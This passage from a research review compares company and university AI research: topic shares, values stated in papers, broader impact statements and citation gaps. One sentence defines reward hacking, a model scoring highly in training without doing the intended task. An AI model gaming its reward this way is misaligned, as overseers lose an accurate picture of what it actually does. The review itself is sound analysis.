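| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Influence on behaviour | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

The gap comes almost entirely from medicine, misinformation and finance. Companies devote twice as large a share of their papers as universities do to accuracy, which covers problems such as invented facts and coding errors. In the other four areas, the two groups' shares are about equal and close to zero.

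These keyword counts are imprecise. The search terms for medicine are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the counts would miss a paper on a chatbot that answers patients' questions unless the paper used one of those terms. The behaviour category includes reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the intended task, and this need not involve users.

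Nur Ahmed and colleagues use a different definition and get a much less favourable result for companies. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024, revised January 2026) covers responsible AI, the critical examination of AI's ethical, social and legal sides. They compared 1,771 firms with 100 universities. Of the 519 firms that had published AI research, 34.5% had been active in responsible AI. The 391 industry papers they analysed on responsible AI covered a narrower range of subjects than the 10,408 academic ones.

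The two studies are compatible, because a paper on getting a model to refuse dangerous requests fits Strauss and colleagues' definition but need not critically examine AI's place in society. Companies publish a good deal on technical safety and rather little on ethics and law.

Findings conflict even on ethics. Färber and Tampakis report that Thilo Hagendorff and Kristof Meding searched for terms related to social impact in about 10,000 papers from three leading machine learning conferences between 2015 and 2019, and found no significant difference between academic and company papers. This older study covers technical conferences, where few papers from either side are about society. Counting terms also gives weight to papers that mention fairness only in passing, so the study is weaker evidence of what papers are about than the newer studies.

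### From few papers to little work

It is tempting to conclude that companies do little work on the subjects they rarely publish on. For several reasons, this doesn't follow.

The 34.5% figure gives equal weight to Google and to a firm with a handful of AI papers. If 5% of all AI papers were on responsible AI, a firm that had published five AI papers and cared about the subject as much as everyone else would still have a 77% chance of having none on it. So if many firms publish few AI papers, we would expect a low share to be active in responsible AI, whatever their attitude to it.

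Chance also affects the comparison of 391 company papers with 10,408 academic ones. A topic that accounts for 0.2% of the academic papers has about 21 of them. If companies had the same interests, there would still be a 46% chance that none of their papers was about it. Any measure of breadth that counts the topics covered will make companies look narrower for this reason alone. Comparing the shares of the larger topics is safer.

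Companies also report some of their work in places that these studies exclude. When they release a model, many publish a system card, which describes the model's risks and the tests it went through. Strauss and colleagues leave system cards out of their sample, though they mention that some discuss the risk that a model will manipulate people. The studies also miss work that companies choose not to publish.

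Some of the work done inside companies is described in papers by outside researchers. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 empirical papers on how companies handle responsible AI, many of which rely on interviews or workshops with people in the industry. Academics took part in 87% of these papers, and company researchers in only about 20%. Counting papers by affiliation would therefore credit most of them to universities, although they describe work inside companies. The review shows that people in companies do this work, but it can't show whether there are enough of them or whether managers listen to them.

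So the counts are poor evidence of how much effort companies make, but better evidence of how much outsiders can learn. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies hold the records of how people use their deployed models and have good reason not to publish anything that might end up in a lawsuit. If a company studies how its chatbot affects lonely teenagers and doesn't share the results, nobody else can check the study or build on it.

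### Specialisation or influence

A more generous reading is that companies specialise in what they are good at and universities do the rest. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) lists reasons why companies do basic AI research. One is that they already own the large datasets and computing systems that modern methods require, which are hard to share with universities for technical, legal and privacy reasons. On this view, it would be wasteful for Google to study court documents while law schools tried to train giant models. The narrow range of topics in company papers would then be harmless as long as others covered the remaining subjects.

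Universities publish more than companies on medicine, law, misinformation and hate speech, and they publish far more overall. Klinger and colleagues concede that some of the variety in academic work may have little value because it could come from researchers who lack the skills or equipment to use newer methods. Companies may also get some of their subjects from the people they hire, since Jurowetzki and colleagues found that academics who worked on deep learning were more likely to move to industry.

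The argument is weakest where the research needs data that only companies have. Universities can study medical chatbots with volunteers or public test questions, but they can't easily find out how millions of people respond to a commercial product over a year. Universities have not filled this gap, as papers on how models influence behaviour make up about 0.4% of both company and university papers.

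Universities may also be following companies instead of complementing them. Hagendorff and Meding found that academic papers took up fashionable terms such as "adversarial" and "reinforcement" about two years after company papers did. The leading American universities also work most closely with companies and cover a narrow range of topics, which suggests the same thing. But the delay doesn't prove influence, since both groups may have reacted to the same results, with companies moving faster because they already had the computing power.

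If specialisation worked perfectly, the field as a whole would stay diverse even as companies became narrower. Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 on two of their three measures, then levelled off from 2017. The pattern held in several versions of the test, including one that sampled the same number of papers from each year. Company participation in AI research almost doubled during the 2010s, but these two trends alone can't show that companies caused the levelling off, because a successful method attracts researchers with or without company money.

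Later events make the 2020 results harder to interpret. Companies' focus on language was then one reason their research looked narrow. Movva and colleagues found that by mid-2023 about 12% of new computer science and statistics preprints on arXiv were related to language models, and that academics wrote most of the research on them. Topic counts can't show whether companies saw early what would work or whether their money and models drew everyone else in.

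## The values that papers state

A stated value is a quality that a paper's text presents as a merit. Two papers on the same topic can state different values. One paper on medical scans may emphasize that its method beats earlier ones on a standard test, while another emphasizes that its method could help hospitals with few specialists. Several research teams have counted which values appear in AI papers and how often.

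The most detailed count of stated values describes influential papers as a whole, not company papers in particular, although it appeared together with figures on the rise of company authors. Only a few studies compare the wording of company and academic papers. Their data end in 2020, and most of the differences they find are small.

### How annotators find values in a text

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) analysed 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. The researchers chose highly cited papers because these reflect and shape what the field admires, and conference papers because page limits force authors to decide what to emphasise. Six people labelled more than 3,500 sentences from the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions.

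They define a value as a property that people consider desirable in a certain kind of thing, such as speed in an antelope. They began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier work, read ten papers together, and added every other value they found. The list grew to 75 values, but the final analysis reports 59, partly because they merged near-synonyms.

An annotator would label the sentence "Our method is 3% more accurate than the best earlier one and trains in half the time" with the values performance, building on past work and efficiency. The annotators also graded how well each paper connected its project to a societal need and how fully it discussed possible harm, and they recorded the authors' employers and funders.

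Pairs of annotators labelled 40% of the papers independently and agreed 87% of the time. Chance alone would produce high agreement, because most values are absent from most sentences. Two people who each ticked a value for one sentence in ten at random would agree 82% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.45 for the values in each paper, which is moderate, 0.60 for the grades on social need and 0.79 for the grades on harm. The annotators agreed more closely about which values were common overall, so the ranking of values is more reliable than any single label.

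The labels are also broad, and some are applied to sentences that mention a quality without clearly praising the paper for having it. Birhane and colleagues print 100 randomly chosen sentences with their labels. They labelled a sentence about lower network layers detecting simple features "simplicity", and a sentence admitting that a paper does not address the error on new data "generalization".

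### What influential papers present as merits

Performance appears in 96% of the 100 papers, generalization (working well on new data or tasks) in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None mentions autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

The order partly depends on how the researchers merged the values. Efficiency combines eight narrower values, including speed, low cost and using less memory, while novelty is a single value, so a paper has more ways to count as valuing efficiency. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) gives 87% for performance, probably from an earlier version of the study, while the published version gives 96%.

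Of the 100 papers, 68 mention no social need, 17 mention one without explaining how their work connects to it, 11 explain the connection to some extent and four explain it rigorously. Two papers mention that their work could do harm, and only one of them discusses the harm.

It is reasonable for some papers not to discuss potential harms. One describes a faster way to carry out a standard mathematical operation, and it is hard to say who that could hurt. But the sample also includes papers on identifying people in images, swapping faces and generating video, and none of these mentions surveillance or deepfakes. Birhane and colleagues have a strong case here, because the dangers of these applications were already well known.

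### More company ties, but no comparison of values

The share of these influential papers with company ties rose sharply between the two periods. "Big Tech" here means the 14 companies that Abdalla and Abdalla counted, plus DeepMind.

| Share of highly cited papers with | 2008/09 | 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|
| A company author | 24% | 55% |
| A Big Tech author | 13% | 47% |
| Any company tie (author or funding) | 45% | 79% |
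| Any Big Tech tie (author or funding) | 21% | 66% |

Over the same period, the share of papers with ties to universities fell to 81%, so companies had almost caught up.

Birhane and colleagues pool all 100 papers when they count values, so they don't report values separately for company-linked papers and other papers, or for the two periods. They leave comparisons between years and conferences to future work. The study shows which values influential papers state and how much company ties have grown, but not whether company and academic papers state different values or whether values changed as those ties grew.

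The closest thing to a trend is in an appendix, where the researchers trained simple software on their labels and ran it on every NeurIPS paper since 1987. Words related to performance gradually became more common. The researchers advise caution about this result, and a gradual rise over three decades could have many causes.

They argue that the growing presence of powerful companies is "consistent with" values that centralise power. That is weak support, because researchers who compete for places at a conference need some shared standard and would probably praise accuracy and speed even if no company took part.

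Comparing values within this sample would not help much either. Only four of the 100 papers don't state performance as a value. Suppose 60 papers had company ties and 40 had none. If all four were among the 40, performance would appear in 100% of the papers with company ties and 90% of the others, the largest possible gap in that direction. Only two papers mention harm, which is too few for a comparison. Counting how often each value appears in a paper, rather than whether it appears, would leave more room for differences.

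### Direct comparisons

*Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) is the source of the keyword comparison that Färber and Tampakis summarised as showing no significant difference. Hagendorff and Meding searched 10,772 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR, a computer vision conference, for terms such as "AI safety", "privacy" and "security" and word stems such as "fairn", "accountab" and "ethic". They calculated the share of papers in each group that contained them.

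The shares for academic and company papers differed by 3.1 percentage points, apparently in favour of academics (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.0, p = 0.034). Chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in a hundred. The difference is just significant at the usual 5% threshold, contrary to the later summary, but it is small. It equals about one year of growth in the share of all papers with such terms, which rose by 3.2 points a year. Hagendorff and Meding conclude that academics cannot claim ethical superiority.

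This method is crude and probably hides some of the difference. The search included reference lists, so a paper that only cites an article with "privacy" in its title counts. The stem "transpar" would also match a vision paper about transparent objects such as glass.

The labels are also imperfect, because the researchers identified employers by searching for certain names. Their company list includes the Vector Institute, a Canadian non-profit, and Data61, part of Australia's national science agency. Their academic list has no entry matching the Georgia Institute of Technology, so a paper by one author there and one at Google would count as pure industry work. And 15–20% of the purely academic papers thank a company in their acknowledgements, a figure that excludes any undisclosed funding. All these errors tend to make the two groups look more alike.

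*How Good Is NLP?* (2021) finds a clearer difference at one language technology conference, ACL 2020, where it sorts papers by the first author's employer. Academics wrote 389 of the 570 papers, about twice as many as everyone else combined. They wrote several times as many papers on social good as industry did, and industry wrote none on the ethics of language technology. But these are counts of topics, which differ between the groups anyway, so they show little about how authors justify work on the same topic. There were also only a few ethics papers, so industry may have written none by chance.

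In 2020, NeurIPS introduced a rule requiring every paper to include a broader impact statement on the possible good and bad consequences of the work. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They counted 1,163 academic papers, 122 industry papers and 613 mixed ones.

Authors could opt out by writing that a statement did not apply to their work. About 11% of academic papers, 7% of industry papers and 9% of mixed papers did so. Eight industry papers opted out, compared with about 13 expected at the academic rate, and chance could easily account for the difference. The researchers found 74 statements ambiguous and counted 45 of them as opt-outs, so some of the labels are judgement calls.

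Opt-out rates differed far more by subject than by employer. A quarter of theory papers opted out, compared with 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. If academics write more theory papers than companies do, that alone would raise their opt-out rate.

The statements had similar themes in all three groups, mainly privacy, fairness, robustness and safety, and differed only slightly in length. Average lengths can be misleading because the longest statement, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, has 4,337 words, while the median is 138. It raises the average for the 35 papers on language processing from 223 words to 340. In a group of 122 papers, it would add about 34 words to the average, even if the other 121 statements were no longer than those in other groups.

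### Counting values by machine

Reading papers by hand limits a study to a few hundred of them. Birhane and colleagues tested whether software could identify the values instead, with poor results. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a program misses cases or raises false alarms, was about 0.5 or lower for most values and 0 for "unifying ideas". The software did better on performance, which authors express in a few standard words such as "accuracy". A study that relied on such software would therefore give too much weight to values that are easy to spot.

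Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, got better results with only ten broad values. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand and built word lists that scored between 0.71 and 0.88. The word lists beat a language model, which was prompted with a few examples, on at least five of the ten values. Language models have become much more capable since the labelling ended in November 2024, so this ranking may no longer hold.

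Jiang and colleagues then ran the word lists on 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Papers on computer architecture and operating systems stress efficiency and performance. Papers on computer vision stress performance, generalizability and novelty, and papers in fields that mix computing with other subjects mention openness more often. In AI subfields, seven of the ten values became more common over time. Jiang and colleagues leave the connection with funding to future work, so they don't compare companies with universities. But their results show that values vary by subfield, and companies and universities publish on different subjects, so such a comparison must allow for subfield.

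Authors' training may affect the values a paper states as much as its subject does. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, trained software on 1,000 hand-labelled sentences to recognise ethical and social concerns, with an F1 score of 0.93. They applied it to the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of 101,919 arXiv papers from 2014 to 2024. Such concerns appeared in an average of 20.9% of sentences for teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars but nobody from the natural sciences or medicine, compared with 7.8% for teams of only computer scientists and engineers. The difference held after controls for year, subfield, team size and length.

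The levels are less certain than the difference, because Markus and colleagues also say that 26% of all sentences are about social concerns, which is more than the average for any type of team.

Their study compares disciplines rather than employers, but employers could differ because their teams have different mixes of disciplines. Suppose 10% of academic papers and 2% of company papers had a social scientist on the team. With the averages above, academic papers would devote 9.1% of their sentences to social concerns and company papers 8.1%, even if every computer scientist wrote the same way wherever they worked. But if companies choose not to hire social scientists, the make-up of the team is a mediator, and the gap is part of companies' effect on what papers say.

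### From text to motive

A paper's stated values don't necessarily reveal what its authors care about, because authors write to get papers accepted. Birhane and colleagues make this point, and conclude that the papers they studied show what authors believe their community values. Professors and company researchers submit to the same conferences and face the same reviewers, some of whom expect a new method to beat every earlier one. A researcher who cares mainly about hospital patients would still write the standard introduction, which names a problem, points to the limits of past work and announces an improvement.

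The 2020 rule at NeurIPS suggests that whether papers discuss harm depends heavily on whether they are asked to. Only two of the 100 influential papers, none of which was written under the rule, mentioned possible harm. Once the conference asked papers to discuss it, 90% included a statement, and 80% of all statements contained a word such as "negative". The samples differ and a word count is a crude measure, but researchers' concern about harm is unlikely to have changed that much in a single year, so the request probably changed what they wrote.

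The broader impact statements that NeurIPS asked for did not always make researchers think hard about the consequences of their work. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) reports that some of the 300 statements coded by hand listed only positive consequences, although the conference had asked for both positive and negative ones. NeurIPS also gave confusing instructions, telling researchers on one page that reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement and warning on another that a paper could be rejected on ethical grounds. In a small survey of researchers, most said they had spent less than two hours on the statement. NeurIPS replaced the separate section with a checklist in 2021.

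The same company can also write differently for different readers. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI's publications, finds that the language of ethics is most visible in academic and collaborative work. Elsewhere it tends to appear in references, dataset names, usage rules or general appeals to social norms. Reading only OpenAI's joint papers with academics would therefore give a different impression of its values than reading all its publications. A company may also edit its papers before release, so the published wording may not be the researchers' own.

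Annotators face another problem when they infer what a paper doesn't state. In *Incentives Of EdTech*, Gaudeau, O'Driscoll and colleagues (2026) read 204 papers from 2024 and 2025 on language technology for education and recorded who stood to benefit. Where a paper didn't say, they inferred it from the task, the setting and the funder. If a testing organisation had paid for a paper on automatic essay marking, for example, they recorded a benefit to industry. This is sensible, but the results can't be used to test whether industry money changes a paper's aims, because the aims were partly inferred from the funder. Annotators agreed on these unstated beneficiaries only 53% of the time, and Gaudeau and colleagues call the results indicative.

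### Conventions carry values too

Critics can accept this and still object that if everyone praises accuracy because reviewers demand it, the demand itself reflects a value and benefits someone.

Suppose a medical test set has 900 patients from a majority group and 100 from a minority. Model A is right for 95% of the majority and 60% of the minority. Model B is right for 92% and 85%. Model A has the higher accuracy by the usual average over all patients, 91.5% against 91.3%, although it is wrong far more often for the minority. This can happen without anyone involved disliking the minority. Counting every patient equally is a choice, and Birhane and colleagues found no discussion of it in the papers they read.

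They make a similar argument about efficiency. Of the papers that value it, only 15% value needing few resources, and none offers evidence that efficiency helps people who have little computing power. Researchers mostly use efficiency to build larger models with the same resources, which benefits those who already have the most. This argument is less convincing than the one about averages, because a method that runs twice as fast also helps a poor laboratory, whether or not its inventors mention that benefit.

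*Automating Ambiguity* (2022) traces the broader point to the philosophy of science, where Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as scientific values, and Helen Longino argued that such values are politically loaded. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2019) apply this kind of analysis to the rise of deep learning. They argue that families of models guide what researchers do, and that social and political values therefore shape which family becomes dominant. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* adds that the field's emphasis on performance encourages later researchers to emphasize it too.

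The critics are right that conventions carry values, but this makes it harder to tell whether companies influenced those values. Company and academic papers would state the same values if companies shaped the conventions and academics adopted them, but also if companies had no influence. A null result like the one for the NeurIPS statements therefore can't distinguish between these explanations. Evidence on timing could help. The critics would have a much stronger case if papers began to stress scale and performance sooner in subfields that companies entered early than in comparable subfields that they entered late.

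### What a decisive study would need

To compare the values that company and academic papers state, a researcher would first have to match each company paper with an academic paper from the same venue and year, on the same narrow topic. The two should also be of the same kind, so that a theoretical paper is not compared with an applied one. Mixed papers should form their own group.

The annotators must not know who wrote the papers, because someone who expects Google to care about scale may find scale in a sentence that they would pass over in a university paper. Names and acknowledgements are easy to delete, but the text may still mention a company's own chips or products. Asking annotators afterwards to guess each paper's origin, and checking whether they do better than chance, would help. Language models could read far more papers, but they may recognise a well-known one from their training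 data even without the names.

Ordinary papers matter for the same reason. Nearly every specialist would recognise the GPT-3 paper with the names removed. Highly cited papers are also a selected group. If readers mainly cite work that promises better performance, highly cited papers from both companies and universities will promise it, however much their other papers differ. Company authors are also unusually common in this group. They appear on 55% of the highly cited papers from 2018/19, compared with 30% of all ICML papers and 35% of all NeurIPS papers in 2019, according to figures that Birhane and colleagues cite.

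The study would have to be large. Suppose 32% of academic papers mention a social need, as in the influential sample, and 22% of company papers do. An 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% threshold would require about 300 papers in each group. If 2% of one group and 4% of the other mentioned harm, detecting the difference would require more than 1,100 in each. NeurIPS 2020 had only 122 industry papers, so the sample would have to cover several years or conferences. Gaudeau and colleagues needed about 45 minutes per paper, though they had a longer list of questions. At that speed, two annotators who each read all 600 papers in the first example would need 900 hours in total.

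Stated values are also harder to interpret in recent papers, because many authors now use language models to polish their prose, as Gaudeau and colleagues did with Claude. Phrases that the models often use may end up in both company and academic papers. Annotators could get around this by also recording what each paper measured. If a paper claims efficiency, they can check whether it reports energy use or only speed. If it claims fairness, they can check whether it gives results for separate groups of people.

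## How large the citation gap is

Most studies find that company-linked AI papers receive more citations than academic ones, but estimates range from no gap to almost five times as many citations. The result depends mostly on which average a study uses and whether its sample includes Google's papers. The detailed comparisons cover papers published up to 2021 or 2022, and only the yearly lists of the 100 most-cited papers reach 2024.

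### Company-funded papers at ten conferences

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* compares citations for 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences, grouped by the funders named in their acknowledgements.

| Funding named in the paper | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Public or non-profit funder | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
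| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

Company-funded papers have about twice the median citation count of papers with other funding, and 1.8 times the mean. Compared with papers that name no funder, they have 8.6 times the median and 6.2 times the mean. The other two groups together average 117 citations per paper, and company-funded papers average 2.6 times as many.

The comparison with other funded papers is the most useful, because in both groups a funder usually chose the researchers or the project. The unfunded group is harder to interpret because it includes papers by company staff who thank no funder. If those papers are highly cited, they raise the unfunded group's average and make the gap look smaller than it is.

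The absolute numbers are doubtful. Multiplying each group's mean by its number of papers gives 6.7 million citations in total, an average of 135 per paper, but the study's abstract gives a total of 2.3 million, an average of 46. The ratios between the groups are correct only if the error affects all three equally. The period is also unclear. The abstract gives it as 1998 to 2022, while the heading of the citation table refers to the last five years. The period matters because companies rarely funded such papers before 2015, and older papers have had longer to collect citations.

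### Why the "high impact" shares mislead

The researchers also say that 12% of company-funded papers have a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Their method of calculation exaggerates the difference.

The h-index of a group of papers is the largest number h such that h of the papers have at least h citations each. For example, ten papers with 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 17 and 960 citations have an h-index of 4, because five of them have at least 4 citations but only four have at least 5. The h5-index is the h-index of papers from a five-year period.

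The 12% is the h5-index divided by the number of papers (570 / 4,801 = 11.9%). One problem is that each group has its own threshold. A company-funded paper counts as high-impact if it has 570 citations, while a publicly funded paper needs 893.

Dividing the h-index by the number of papers also favours small groups. For example, if the paper ranked r by citations in a group of 100 has 100/r citations, the first has 100, the second 50 and the tenth 10. The h-index is therefore 10, or 10% of the group. If a group of 10,000 papers has the same distribution, the paper ranked r has 10,000/r citations and the hundredth has 100, so the h-index is 100, or only 1% of the group. Papers in the two groups are equally likely to reach any given number of citations, but the smaller group scores ten times as high.

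In general, suppose that the share of papers with at least x citations is c/x, where c is larger for groups that do better. Statisticians call this a power law with exponent 1. In a group of N papers, the h-index is the number at which N × c/h = h, so:

h = √(cN), and h/N = √(c/N)

The group with other funding is 5.25 times as large as the company-funded group, so even if c were the same for both, the company-funded group's share would be √5.25 ≈ 2.3 times as high. The observed ratio is 3.3. To account for the difference, c would have to be about 2.1 times as large for company-funded papers, making them about 2.1 times as likely to reach any given high number of citations. That is close to the gap in medians.

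The correction for group size depends on the shape of the citation distribution. If the share of papers with at least x citations were inversely proportional to the square of x, group size alone would produce a ratio of 3.0 and explain nearly all of the difference. A single threshold for all papers, such as the most-cited 1%, would avoid the problem.

The undivided h-index has the opposite bias because it rises with the number of papers, which is why publicly funded papers have the highest h5-index in the table. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* reports that Jee and colleagues found that papers by company researchers alone had a greater impact than other papers on several measures, including the h-index. If they compared undivided h-indexes, the company papers scored higher despite being fewer, which would be stronger evidence than the 12%.

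### How much funding explains

The funding study contains a second error, which also makes funding look more important than it is. The researchers report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and say that funding type therefore accounts for 13.3% of the variance in citations. But the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, which is about 1.8%. They also attribute the correlation to Levene's test, which checks whether groups are equally spread out and doesn't produce a correlation, so it is unclear how they got the number.

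Who funded a paper can account for only 1.8% of the variation in citations even when one group's median is double the other's. Citations vary so much within each group that knowing who funded a paper barely helps predict its citation count, but the difference between the groups is still clear when averaged over thousands of papers.

### What company-funded papers cite

The funding study's full title also claims "Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias" for company-funded papers. Both claims are about the papers' reference lists, where the groups differ much less than they do in citations received.

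The ten most-cited subject areas receive 77% of the references in company-funded papers, 75% in papers with other funding and 72% in unfunded papers. The researchers interpret this as lower thematic diversity in company-funded work. The result points in the same direction as the arXiv comparison by Klinger and colleagues, but a gap of two percentage points between the funded groups is weak evidence on its own.

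The researchers measured insularity by taking the share of company-funded papers' citations that go to other company-funded papers and subtracting the average share of citations to company-funded papers across all three groups. The result is 2 percentage points. Because that average includes company-funded papers themselves, their share is about 3 points above the average of the other two groups. But the other two groups favour their own papers more strongly, so company-funded papers are the least insular of the three by this measure.

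By 2022, 15% of the references in company-funded papers went to other company-funded papers. That share had grown by 41% since 2018, but the share of references to company-funded work had also grown by 44% in papers with other funding and by 39% in unfunded papers. All three shares grew partly because there were more company-funded papers to cite.

The differences in the age of cited work are also small. The age of a citation is the number of years between the citing and cited papers, so a 2022 paper that cites work from 2010 and 2020 has an average citation age of seven years. The average is 4.79 years for company-funded papers, 4.92 for papers with other funding and 5.03 for unfunded papers (5.08 in the appendix). The gap of about seven weeks between the two funded groups is statistically clear with this many papers, but too small to suggest a different attitude to older research.

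The researchers also propose a citation preference ratio, which divides the citations a group receives by the number it would receive if citations were proportional to its share of papers. A group with 10% of the papers and 15% of the citations would score 1.5. By 2021, AI papers cited company-funded work more than its share of papers would predict. But unfunded work scored higher than company-funded work until 2022, which is hard to reconcile with its median of 10 citations. Unfunded work may have scored higher because reference lists go back decades and many older papers have no recorded funder.

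### Company authors and the weight of Google

Färber and Tampakis compare papers by affiliation instead of funding and include journals and less prestigious conferences. Among AI papers published since 2012, those with only company authors have a mean of 83.6 citations, almost five times the mean of about 17 for papers with only university authors. Papers with both kinds of author have a mean of 70.

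A few papers account for much of this gap. Google's 2018 paper on the language model BERT had more than 15,000 citations in these data. The sample has about 1,500 company papers, so this paper alone adds about 10 citations to the company mean. Google wrote about one in seven of the company papers and received more than half of all company citations. Without Google, the company mean falls to 41.3, which is 2.4 times the academic mean, and the company median is 5. Without the top three companies, the mean falls to 24.3, or 1.4 times the academic mean, and the median is 4. Both medians are still slightly above the academic median of 3.

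Färber and Tampakis didn't also remove the leading universities, so the test is somewhat unfair to companies. Removing them would probably have had a smaller effect, because Berkeley, the most-cited university, has about 53,000 citations, roughly 4% of the academic total.

Citation rates also vary between companies. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) reports that, over 13 years, OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind had the most citations relative to their number of publications. Tencent, Baidu and Huawei had fewer, especially per author. The industry average therefore depends on which companies publish the most in a given sample.

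To reduce the influence of famous papers, Färber and Tampakis ranked all papers by citations and scored each one from 1 (the bottom half) to 6 (the top 1%). A random selection of papers would average 1.91. Academic papers average almost exactly that, because they make up most of the sample. Company papers average 2.34 and mixed papers 2.67, although company papers are slightly more likely than mixed papers to reach the top 1%.

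They repeated the analysis for papers from five major AI conferences and for papers in electrical engineering.

| Sample | Authors | Papers | Mean | Median | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI conferences | University | 19,800 | 24.3 | 5 | 1.88 |
| AI conferences | Company | 1,200 | 80.1 | 5 | 2.11 |
| AI conferences | Mixed | 3,300 | 37.6 | 8 | 2.21 |
| Electrical engineering | University | 110,000 | 8.3 | 2 | 1.98 |
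| Electrical engineering | Company | 6,000 | 7.4 | 2 | 1.95 |
| Electrical engineering | Mixed | 6,000 | 9.9 | 3 | 2.24 |

At the AI conferences, company papers average 3.3 times as many citations as academic papers, but the medians are the same. The company lead comes from papers cited well above the median. The most-cited company paper, with 13,138 citations, adds about 11 citations to the company mean. In electrical engineering, company papers have no citation advantage. Färber and Tampakis take this as a hint that AI is unique. One other field is too few to establish that, but it does show that a company name doesn't attract extra citations in every field.

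The gap is also fairly recent. For papers published in 2012, the three groups had nearly identical mean citation counts. For 2015, the means were about 300 for company papers, 200 for mixed papers and 21 for university papers. With roughly 150 company papers a year, though, a few highly cited ones can produce such a peak. Färber and Tampakis summarise a study by Hartmann and Henkel of 15,000 papers from 2004 to 2016, which found that company and academic papers had a similar impact. The difference in timing may explain that result. The gap narrows again for the latest papers in the data, probably because they had little time to collect citations.

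### Attention online

Färber and Tampakis also used scores from Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of papers in news articles, blogs, policy documents and social media. They found scores for about 13,600 of their papers. The median score is 3 in all three groups, but the mean is 28.6 for company papers, 12.9 for mixed papers and 12.0 for university papers.

The company mean comes from only 294 papers, one of which scored 3,051. Without that paper, the mean would be about 18, which is about 1.5 times the university mean instead of 2.4 times. Company papers are slightly ahead on the six-class score, at 2.10 against 1.91 for university papers. Eleven percent of company papers are in the top fifth for both citations and online attention, compared with 6% of university papers.

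Färber and Tampakis conclude that papers with company authors are of higher quality, provided that they are not considerably less plausible or original. They didn't measure plausibility or originality, so this condition is untested. Online attention is also weak evidence of quality, because a large company's press office and many followers can draw attention to a paper whatever its merits.

### Why universities still write most of the top papers

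CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared leading American companies with universities that publish on machine learning. Nearly all the major companies published far fewer papers than the universities, but their papers received significantly more citations on average. Even so, CSET found that papers written only by university authors have made up a stable majority of the 100 most-cited papers each year since 2010.

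Papers with a company author can be more likely to be highly cited even if universities produce most of the highly cited papers, because universities publish so many more papers. Suppose that 10,000 papers appear in a year, 9,000 from universities alone and 1,000 with a company author, and that a company-linked paper is three times as likely as a university paper to be among the 100 most cited. Universities would then have 75 of the top 100 papers and companies 25. In this example, company-linked papers would need to be more than nine times as likely to reach the top 100 to make up the majority.

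The size of the gap also depends on how joint papers are counted. CSET's *Multinational corporations*, summarizing research by Simon Rodriguez, Tim Hwang and Rebecca Gelles, notes that companies' most successful papers are most often collaborations with universities. Counting only papers written entirely inside companies therefore misses much of their most-cited work.

Company-only papers on Stanford HAI's top-100 lists fell from 19 for 2022 to six for 2024. By Bouchard's count, only about 2% of AI papers have company authors alone, so six in the top 100 would still be about three times their share, and the drop doesn't mean that company papers have lost their advantage. But six is a small number, and the 2024 papers are still collecting citations.

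### The chance of reaching the top tenth

Chow and Poon's *Visibility Is Not Disruption* uses a measure that avoids several of these problems. It covers 399,881 AI articles and preprints from 2010 to 2021 in OpenAlex, and checks whether each paper's citations in its first five years put it in the top 10% of papers from the same year. Older papers therefore have no advantage, and a paper with 15,000 citations counts the same as any other in the top 10%.

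After statistical adjustment, the chance of being among the most-cited tenth of papers was 9.4% for academic papers, 15.4% for mixed papers and 19.3% for industry papers. The industry figure is about twice the academic one, which is close to the gap in median citations between company-funded and other funded papers.

Industry papers are ahead of mixed papers here, but mixed papers have the higher median and overall score in Färber and Tampakis's data. The adjustment may explain the different order. The choice of measure may too, since they also found company papers ahead at the very top.

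Chow and Poon describe their results as associations, not effects of working for a company. They find the opposite order on a measure of disruption, where academic papers lead. Their data came from a May 2026 copy of OpenAlex, so only some of the 2021 papers had a full five years to collect citations. Papers published after ChatGPT's release won't have five years of citations until late 2027 at the earliest.

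## Field, venue, year and team size as explanations of the gap

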